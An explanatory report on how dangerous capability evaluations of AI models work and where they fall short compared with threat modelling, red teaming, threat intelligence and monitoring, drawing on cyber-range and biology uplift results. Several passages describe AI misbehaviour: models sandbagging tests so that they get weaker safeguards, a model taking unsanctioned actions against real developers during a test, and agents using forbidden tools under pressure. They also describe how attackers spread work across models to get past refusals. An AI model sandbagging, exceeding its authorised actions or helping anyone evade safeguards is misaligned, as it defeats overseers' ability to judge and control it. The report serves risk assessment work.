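# Dangerous capability evaluations and the rest of AI risk assessment: threat modelling, red teaming, threat intelligence and monitoring after release

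## What does a dangerous capability evaluation leave out of the risk?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly before a model's release, and companies use the results when deciding whether to release the model and with what protections. The results describe the model, but the expected harm also depends on who wants to do harm, whether they can use the model for it, and how well their targets can resist.

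Other specialists gather evidence on those points. Threat modellers work out who could cause a given harm and by what steps. Red teams attack a system to find where it fails. Threat intelligence analysts investigate real adversaries, and monitoring teams watch how people use a model after release. Developers draw on all of this work, to varying degrees, when they assess a release.

### A test in plain terms

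The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes one of the more demanding tests. Novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. The materials can be harmless. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, suggests a pathogen that does not spread between people but poses similar practical difficulties.

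Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the novices finish the sequence without the model and 20% finish it with the model. The gap of 15 percentage points is the uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. Most tests cost far less than this. In the most common kind in 2024, according to Karnofsky, the model did an easier task, such as answering questions in biology or chemistry. A model that did badly on those questions would be unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons.

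Testers usually first reduce or remove the model's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and access limits that stop people from using it for harm. A model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer correctly, so removing the refusals gives a cleaner measure of ability. However, the tested model then differs from the product most users will get.

### Ability, propensity and risk

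Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do but not what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. A model could score high on capability and low on propensity, or the reverse. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity by giving an AI agent simulated tools that supply dangerous capabilities in cyberattack, biological and chemical work, and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). The permitted tool keeps returning errors while the pressure to finish the job rises, and the researchers record whether the agent uses the forbidden tool. Because the tools supply the capability, the result depends little on the model's own skill in a field such as biology.

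Propensity matters most when a model might act harmfully without anyone asking it to. When a person misuses the model, the harmful intention comes from that person, and the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to comply.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as is standard in risk management, as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A capability score includes neither. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running dangerous capability evaluations, treats dangerous capability as a potential and lists other factors that determine whether harm occurs: the setting in which the model runs, what the user intends, and any filtering of the model's output.

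### The chain from ability to harm

Take a criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. For an AI model to contribute to that harm, several things have to happen:

- **Motive.** Someone wants to attack and is willing to run the risk of getting caught.
- **Access.** The group can use a sufficiently capable model, through an ordinary account, a stolen copy or a free download.
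- **Safeguards overcome.** The group gets the model to help despite its refusals and filters, and keeps its account long enough to finish.
- **Remaining steps completed.** The group does everything that the model does not do for it, which may include choosing the target, delivering the malicious code and collecting the money.
- **Defences beaten.** The hospital has left a flaw unrepaired, and its staff do not stop the intrusion in time.
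- **Damage done.** The hospital loses a morning's appointments, or patients die. Much depends on whether it kept backups.

A capability test mainly shows which of the remaining steps the model can perform, or help a person to perform, and so how many the group must still manage alone. It can also cover some of the defences if the testers build a realistic network with working alarms. It does not measure motive, or access, which depends on the terms of release and the security of the developer's own systems. Testers who switch off a model's safeguards deliberately exclude them from the test, but some test suites include them. *FUSE*, for example, has a separate stage that measures how easily an attacker can bypass them. The Frontier Model Forum's report also leaves out the effectiveness of new safeguards, along with the alignment of models (whether they behave as intended) and monitoring for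 harm after release.

The links also affect one another. A model that can act as an expert adviser speeds up existing attackers and also lets more people act on a motive they already have. Karnofsky makes this argument for chemical and biological weapons, where few people have the necessary expertise and fewer still would want to use it to cause harm. Tight control of DNA synthesis, however, might make a weapon infeasible even for someone with excellent advice, which would reduce the risk from the model without changing its evaluation score.

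When the AI system is itself the actor, only the first links in the chain change. The model's propensity replaces human motive, and the barriers it must overcome include the isolation of the machine it runs on.

In principle, a low score is more informative than a high one. If a model cannot help with a step at which nearly all attackers fail, that step still protects the target, however many people want to attack and however weak the safeguards are. A high score settles much less, because strong safeguards or a lack of willing attackers may still prevent harm. This is a good reason to test ability first. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

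### The other four activities

| Activity | Question | When | Evidence | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who could cause this harm, by what steps, and where would AI help? | Before testers design their tests, with revisions as models and defences change | Written scenarios built from past cases and expert judgement | Routes that nobody imagined |
| Red teaming | How could an adversary make this system fail? | Mostly before release, and again when safeguards change | Attacks that worked, with the methods used | Failures the team missed, and how many real people would try |
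| Threat intelligence | Which real adversaries use AI, and how? | Continuously, often starting from an incident or a suspicious account | Case histories of particular actors | Adversaries who stay hidden or use models the investigators cannot observe |
| Post-deployment monitoring | How do people use the released model, and what follows? | From release onwards | Usage records, automated alerts, incident reports | Use outside the monitored service, and intentions behind ordinary-looking requests |

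Usage of these terms varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, classes threat modelling as a way to identify risks, and model evaluation and red teaming as ways to analyse them. It puts continuous monitoring under mitigation, because the systems that observe a model in use can also limit its behaviour. Red teaming also overlaps with capability testing. When an expert spends a week coaxing dangerous knowledge out of a model, companies call the work red teaming in one document and capability evaluation in another. A capability test measures what the model can do, whereas red teaming, as the term is used here, looks for failures in a system, above all in its safeguards.

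Threat modelling comes before the tests and shapes them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a process in which analysts identify plausible routes to harm, use them to decide what level of capability would be dangerous, and only then design evaluations to detect when a model is approaching that level. If the analysts overlook a route, the tests will probably miss it too.

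Threat intelligence and monitoring are easy to confuse, since both rely on records of real use and the same company may do both. Monitoring applies the same automated checks to every conversation it covers, nearly all of them innocent, and counts or flags what it finds. Threat intelligence focuses on particular adversaries. If a monitor flags a request for code that encrypts a computer's files, the user could be a student, a security professional or a criminal, and the request alone may not show which. An investigator looks for linked accounts, compares the code with software recovered from recent attacks, and consults outside sources. The result might be an account of what one extortion group wanted, what it used the model for, and which steps it took without AI. Monitoring staff can then write new alerts based on the group's habits.

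Investigations and monitoring each also pick up things that the other misses. An investigation can follow a group onto a rival company's model, which the first company's monitoring doesn't cover. Monitoring can detect trouble that involves no adversary, such as a harmful behaviour that nobody noticed in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. That finding comes from AI companies' security analyses, and a count of flagged requests could not have established it.

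### How test results became release rules

This division of labour predates most of the tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and other institutes, proposed two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations would establish how far a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations would establish whether it was inclined to do so. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both kinds of evaluation would feed into a risk assessment, which would inform decisions about training, release and security. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested whether the models could self-proliferate.

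Shevlane and colleagues also offered a rule of thumb. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, developers assume the worst about the other conditions for harm, namely that a user or the model itself has the motive and can apply the model's abilities. This is a sensible precaution because developers cannot know the intentions of every future user. The rule cannot be used to estimate how likely the harm is, and Shevlane and colleagues did not claim that it could. The first limitations they listed were factors beyond the AI system and threat models that nobody has thought of. They also warned that too much trust in test results could give companies a false sense of security and lead them to release risky models.

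Late in 2023 companies began to publish policies that tied test results to action. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, summarizes it as a rule that if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. His example shows how much detail the description of the capability needs. The capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The protections must ensure that a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from the released model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let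 them run it without restrictions. Since tests are imprecise, the developer can allow a margin for error by acting when a model comes near the threshold.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that capability thresholds of this type are now the usual basis of company safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without human direction at every stage. The designation required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. The thresholds may change, because *OpenAI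 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising the framework that contains them.

### The objection that ability is not risk

OpenAI's description of the Critical level covers what the model can do and how well protected the target systems are. It doesn't estimate how many people would attempt such attacks, how many would get past the safeguards, or how much damage they would do. Koessler and colleagues object to capability thresholds for this reason, calling capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They observe that companies setting thresholds in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. The resulting thresholds can be too strict if attackers lack access or society has strengthened its defences. They can also be inconsistent, because a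 company might set its cyber threshold where the expected damage is small and its biological threshold where it is large, and have no way to notice the difference.

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper's example of an equivalent for AI is a cap on the rise in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed typically set no explicit numerical limit like this.

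Aviation regulators can count flights and crashes, but no one has comparable records of AI-assisted catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues accept this. They recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds. They would still base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because numerical estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release. This justifies capability thresholds as a stopgap, provided someone keeps checking them against the other steps between capability and harm. Attackers learn and defenders repair their systems, so a threshold that matched a tolerable level of risk one year may be too strict or too lax the next.

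## What can a capability test show?

Capability thresholds depend on tests, and testers choose among methods that differ greatly in realism and in the resources they need. A program can ask a model hundreds of questions and mark the answers, while a trial with human participants can occupy a laboratory for two months. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which developers start with comparisons that need few resources, then move to more realistic tests once a model scores too high for those comparisons to rule out danger. In practice the stages often overlap.

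### Knowledge questions

The cheapest test is an exam, in which testers fix the questions, answer key and prompt wording, then score the share of correct answers, often alongside human experts' scores. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on chemistry questions and 38% on biology questions. The most capable models now score far above the biology experts.

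A high score shows that the model has the knowledge and can produce it when a specialist has phrased the question. AISI considers this far from enough to provide the kind of help that a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

A low score can be more conclusive than a high one. If a new model does consistently worse than an older one that the company already judged safe to release without safeguards, the company can infer that the new model is acceptable too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. The inference fails if the model refused questions it could have answered, or if it has gained an ability that the questions do not test, such as operating a computer. Scores can also be too high if the questions and answers were in the training data.

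### Isolated technical challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a format from security competitions, the tester hides a string of text (the flag) in a flawed program or machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Every model gets the same target, tools and token limit (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Scoring is automatic because the model either produces the flag or does not.

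Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges in AISI's collection. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some testers have models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one such suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite.

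Success on a challenge shows that the model has one skill and can use it unaided. Such challenges suit what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, in which experts identify a step where most attackers fail and testers check whether the model can perform it. The step remains an obstacle if the model fails. If the model succeeds, the developer loses one reason for confidence but doesn't yet know whether the model could perform the other steps.

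### Simulated networks

Real intrusions involve dozens of connected steps across many machines. To test models on this kind of attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network with vulnerabilities) that represents a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours.

Each model got the same network, the same goal and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the testers counted the steps it completed. The testers told each model whether it had finished but gave it no feedback on partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). A 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

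Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all 10. Its seven unfinished attempts therefore stopped after 17 or 18 steps on average, little further than Opus 4.6 got, so most of the improvement in the average came from the three complete attempts. An attacker who can keep trying benefits from even occasional success. With a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of finishing at least once.

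AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, chance alone could easily produce a rise from 3 to 6. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which also suggests that it was more capable. Test results therefore apply only to the checkpoint tested, and a developer who releases a later one may be releasing a more capable model than the testers saw.

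The Last Ones is much easier to attack than a defended network. Nobody monitors it or responds to intrusions, it lacks security tools that companies often run, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it has access. Because the test lacked these defences, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

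AISI's next ranges were harder. On 1 December 2026 it published results from a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The goal was to recover the password hash of an administrator in the simulated company's research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

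Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the builders had switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The official also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The evidence now covers well-configured networks as well as weak ones, but not networks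 where someone is trying to stop the intruder.

### Trials with people

Cyber ranges measure what a model does alone. When a person must do the work by hand, as in a biology laboratory, testers need human participants. In a randomised trial, they assign participants at random to work with or without the model and keep other conditions the same. The difference between the groups' results, called uplift, reflects any problems participants have in turning the model's answers into results, such as a novice failing to notice that an answer is wrong.

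*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a common laboratory virus as the stand-in. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The funders included an association of AI developers, which had a seat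 on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

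Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between cutting success by about a quarter and more than doubling it. The data are compatible with no effect and with a doubling, which could matter a great deal. They are evidence against a fivefold or tenfold gain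 on a typical task, at least for novices like these using the models they had.

How participants used the models, and the answers they got, suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often proposed wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice using AI might have benefited more. The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so its ratio is only one input to an estimate of harm.

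The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, so these results don't settle what 2026 models can do for a novice. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

Research on cyberattacks shows how quickly a finding like this can go out of date. In an earlier trial at RAND, an American research organisation, people attempted capture-the-flag challenges with chatbots from August 2025, and the uplift was not statistically significant. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total,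 from prompts with no meaningful security knowledge. Biology may change more slowly, because a software agent cannot do the novice's laboratory work. The cyber results are still a reason to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models rather than assume that its result holds.

### Passing and failing are not equally informative

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can put a lower bound on a model's abilities, for example by showing that it can exploit a particular flaw, but not an upper one. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Elicitation is the work of bringing abilities out, through tools, prompts, extra computing or further training.

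Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which initially exploited 5% of the flaws in a benchmark of common memory errors in software. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies tools and feeds results back. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had relied on the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

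The effect of extra computation is easier to measure. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger token budgets than usual and recorded how many tasks they had solved as token use increased. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. A fixed budget can therefore understate a model's ability by very different amounts on different tests.

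To judge whether a model's score is still rising when its budget runs out, they compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = [y(limit) − y(limit ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points and g is the rate of gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A g below 1 counts as little remaining growth. As an invented example, suppose a model has solved 60% of the tasks after 25 million tokens and 61% after 50 million. The tokens doubled, and the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so g is 1 divided by 0.301, or about 3.3. That is above the threshold, so the score is still rising even though the last doubling added only one point. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million.

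A score that stops rising as the budget grows is also ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones because it had reached the limit of its ability, but in other tests a time limit or poor handling of a long record of earlier work could produce the same plateau. They recommend that testers report scores across a range of budgets and describe the set-up they used.

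A pass proves that the model can do what it did, which may differ from what the testers meant to measure. In the RAND tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. In Zero Energy, the models could skip the first stage of the break-in because the router was misconfigured. Testers therefore have to read the record of a run before they count it as a success.

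### When a negative result can count

To assess misuse, developers need to know what attackers can get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is a more manageable standard. If testers are better at elicitation than any likely attacker, their failure is evidence that attackers will fail too. Testers can use a version of the model that has had no safety training and train it further on the dangerous task.

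Failure on a test is stronger evidence when the test has a safety margin, for example when the test task is easier than the real one. If a skilled team with a specially trained model can't complete the easier task, a novice with an ordinary account is unlikely to complete the harder one.

This reply works only if the attackers don't have the model's weights and are less capable than the testers. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can use the same methods as the testers. The second condition is plausible for amateurs but much less so for a state. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that evaluations at the time would miss important threats or fail to draw out models' full capabilities. The rising scores at the limit of AISI's cyber tests suggest that elicitation was still incomplete in 2026.

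The margin also has to last until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers expect warning signs before dangerous abilities appear, but that both could arrive together. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its isolated cyber tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. At that rate a margin of two doublings would last a little over nine months, but AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. A pass-or-fail score may give no warning at all. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra.

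A negative result is most reliable as evidence about the risk from amateurs who use a model through the developer's own service, and about the months just after the test. It's least reliable for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before. This need not affect a capability test, since a capture-the-flag challenge is openly an exercise and the score is valid if the model tries its best. Awareness becomes a problem if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility that a model could recognise a test of hacking skill and do badly on purpose,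 so that its developer applies weaker protections than the model needs. They give no measurements of how often this happens. The Frontier Model Forum includes sandbagging among the explanations that developers should check before they accept a low score.

Further training on a task can reveal what a model is able to do, even if the model deliberately underperforms on tests. This training requires examples from humans, who have none for a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet.

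Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it casts doubt on negative results but not positive ones. If Mythos Preview takes over a simulated network, the result sets a lower bound on its capability whether or not the model knew the network was simulated. Recognising the test is a bigger problem for tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass them.

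### Tests that models have outgrown

Once models score close to the maximum, a test still shows that they have the ability, but it can no longer rank them or show how fast they are improving. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. It had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate the task length at which models start to fail.

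The Decoder reports that The Last Ones became much easier for models within months, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the full simulation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor", meaning that models may be capable of more than the test showed.

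When models outgrow a test, developers also lose the simplest way to clear a model, which is to show that it fails at something easier than the real attack. They must then build harder tests or rely on safeguards. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful cyber tests will probably need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests cost much more to build, and their results will depend partly on how good the defenders are.

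### Evidence that only a test can give

Capability tests can produce evidence before a model is released to the public. AISI often gets access to models before launch, so a developer can learn that a model can take over a network while there is still time to add safeguards or hold it back. A test involves no real victims as long as it stays contained, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026.

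Tests also allow controlled comparison. After a real intrusion, investigators may struggle to tell whether it succeeded because of the attacker's skill, the victim's mistakes or the AI model. AISI can run several models against the same network with the same goal, repeat each run ten times and attribute most of any large difference to the models. Hong and colleagues could similarly attribute most of any large difference in people's performance to AI access, because they assigned that access at random.

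Finally, tests can reveal abilities that no attacker has yet used. In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen similar behaviour in its earlier ranges. A developer that relied on criminal investigations to find this behaviour would learn of it only after someone had used it against a real network.

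## Who might misuse a model, and by what route?

AISI's tests show that a model can take over a simulated company network. Some attackers could already take over a real one without AI, some would still fail with it, and for others the model would supply the one skill they lack. Threat modellers try to tell these cases apart, and they write up their reasoning in a document called a threat model.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out one of the more detailed public procedures. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for companies that build large general-purpose models. The January 2025 text is a second public draft, and NIST still listed it as a current draft in March 2026.

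### Writing a threat model

NIST recommends that developers write their threat models before they train a model, using evidence of what people have done with similar models. In outline, the analysts:

1. Name the harm. "Cyber misuse" is too vague to test for, but large-scale theft of industrial designs is specific enough.
2. List the actors who might cause it. A developer can't predict what each attacker will do, so NIST suggests grouping them by motive and sophistication. The groups might include criminals after a ransom, governments after secrets, people who sell access to networks, political activists and individuals who want to cause harm.
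3. Describe each group's skills, money, time and existing access, and how strongly it wants the result.
4. Write out the steps from the first preparations to the damage. For cyberattacks, analysts can start from published catalogues of attackers' techniques.
5. Find the bottleneck, where most attempts fail or cost the most.
6. Ask what the model changes at that step, compared with the tools the group can already get.

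NIST describes three ways in which a model could increase cyberattacks. Automation lets the same people attack more often. Attainment means an average attempt is more likely to succeed, for example because the attacker can use a more sophisticated technique. Accessibility means more people can attempt the attack. Because automated attacks can be cheap, automation can also make it worthwhile to target victims who would bring in too little money to justify an expert's time.

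Even short lists of actors, targets and methods produce more scenarios than anyone can study. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks. They dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that have been common, but deliberately kept a few novel elements.

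The analysts then had to decide how finely to divide each attack. Small steps make it easier to see where a model helps and which test is relevant, but they also commit the analysts to a particular route, and a real attacker may take another. An expert who instead estimates how often a state team gets into a network by any means can allow for routes nobody has written down.

### Five levels of attacker

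Murray and colleagues recommend the scale of attackers from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. The report defines five levels of operational capacity (OC) to help determine how well an AI company must protect its models' weights against different thieves.

| Level | Kind of operation | What the attacker can afford |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | A hobbyist's efforts, or a more experienced hacker's completely untargeted attacks |
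| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Moderate effort by a professional, or a capable group's untargeted and low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | The resources of a leading criminal group, a well-funded terrorist organisation or an industrial spy, or the access that a disgruntled employee already has |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-level infrastructure that already exists, and methods beyond the reach of most criminals |
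| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The equivalent of up to 1,000 leading specialists working for years, up to $1 billion for one operation, and access built up over decades |

The levels classify operations, so one organisation can appear at more than one level. A capable criminal group may operate at OC2 when it attacks many targets and at OC3 when it concentrates on a valuable one. The biggest change comes between OC3 and OC4. RAND identified eight attack methods that are probably infeasible for anyone up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5.

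The scale covers only capacity. A state agency may be able to extort money from a hospital but have no wish to, so motive needs its own entry in the threat model. OC3 is also very broad, since an angry employee and a criminal syndicate have little in common beyond the ability to do serious damage.

### What a more capable attacker adds

Advanced attackers are more patient than most testers. A capability test may last hours or weeks, whereas most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. They can wait for a suitable flaw to appear and build tools for a single target. The cost of one operation can also be misleadingly low, because they can reuse what they already have. In RAND's example, an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can use it repeatedly for much less.

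A well-organised group can divide a task among many accounts so that no single conversation reveals its purpose, and take any step that one model refuses to another model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might handle the sensitive step while a stronger commercial model does the routine programming. Testers usually examine one model at a time, so they can miss what a combination of models makes possible. Murray and colleagues make the related point that an ability that seems tolerable alone may cause concern in combination with another.

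The attacker may also get better access than an ordinary customer. NIST distinguishes unauthorised use, in which someone misuses access that the developer granted, from unauthorised access, in which someone breaks in. If a developer gives vetted customers a model with fewer restrictions, an attacker has a reason to steal those customers' passwords. Someone who steals the weights escapes the developer's monitoring as well as its restrictions. Insiders make theft easier. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the OC scale to the theft of AI companies' technical know-how. The people consulted for the paper rated human intelligence threats, which work through people rather than computers, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5.

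Finally, a strong attacker may put more work into elicitation than the evaluators did. A state agency could write the kind of surrounding software that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. NIST advises evaluators to allow for any gap between their resources and the attacker's when they interpret a result. It also acknowledges that an organisation may lack the time, infrastructure or rare expertise to imitate a malicious actor accurately, so evaluators may not be able to measure that gap.

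### One model in different hands

Suppose someone wants to steal confidential designs from a mid-sized manufacturer with ordinary security. A new model can coach the attacker through each step of the intrusion using known techniques, but it can't find new flaws. The table gives invented chances of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Novice alone | Novice with the model | State team alone | State team with the model |
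|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 10% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Reach the server that holds the designs | 5% | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Copy the files out unnoticed | 20% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Complete all three | 0.1% | 8% | 65% | 69% |

The bottom row is the product of the three figures above it. The novice's chance of success rises eightyfold, with the largest increase at the bottleneck, reaching the server, where the chance rises eightfold. The state team gains only about 4 percentage points, because a step that already works 90% of the time can improve by at most a ninth.

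The table does not account for time. If the model halves the hours the state team spends on each target, the team can attack twice as many manufacturers with almost the same chance of success at each one. That gain comes from automation, and a test that measures only success rates would not detect it.

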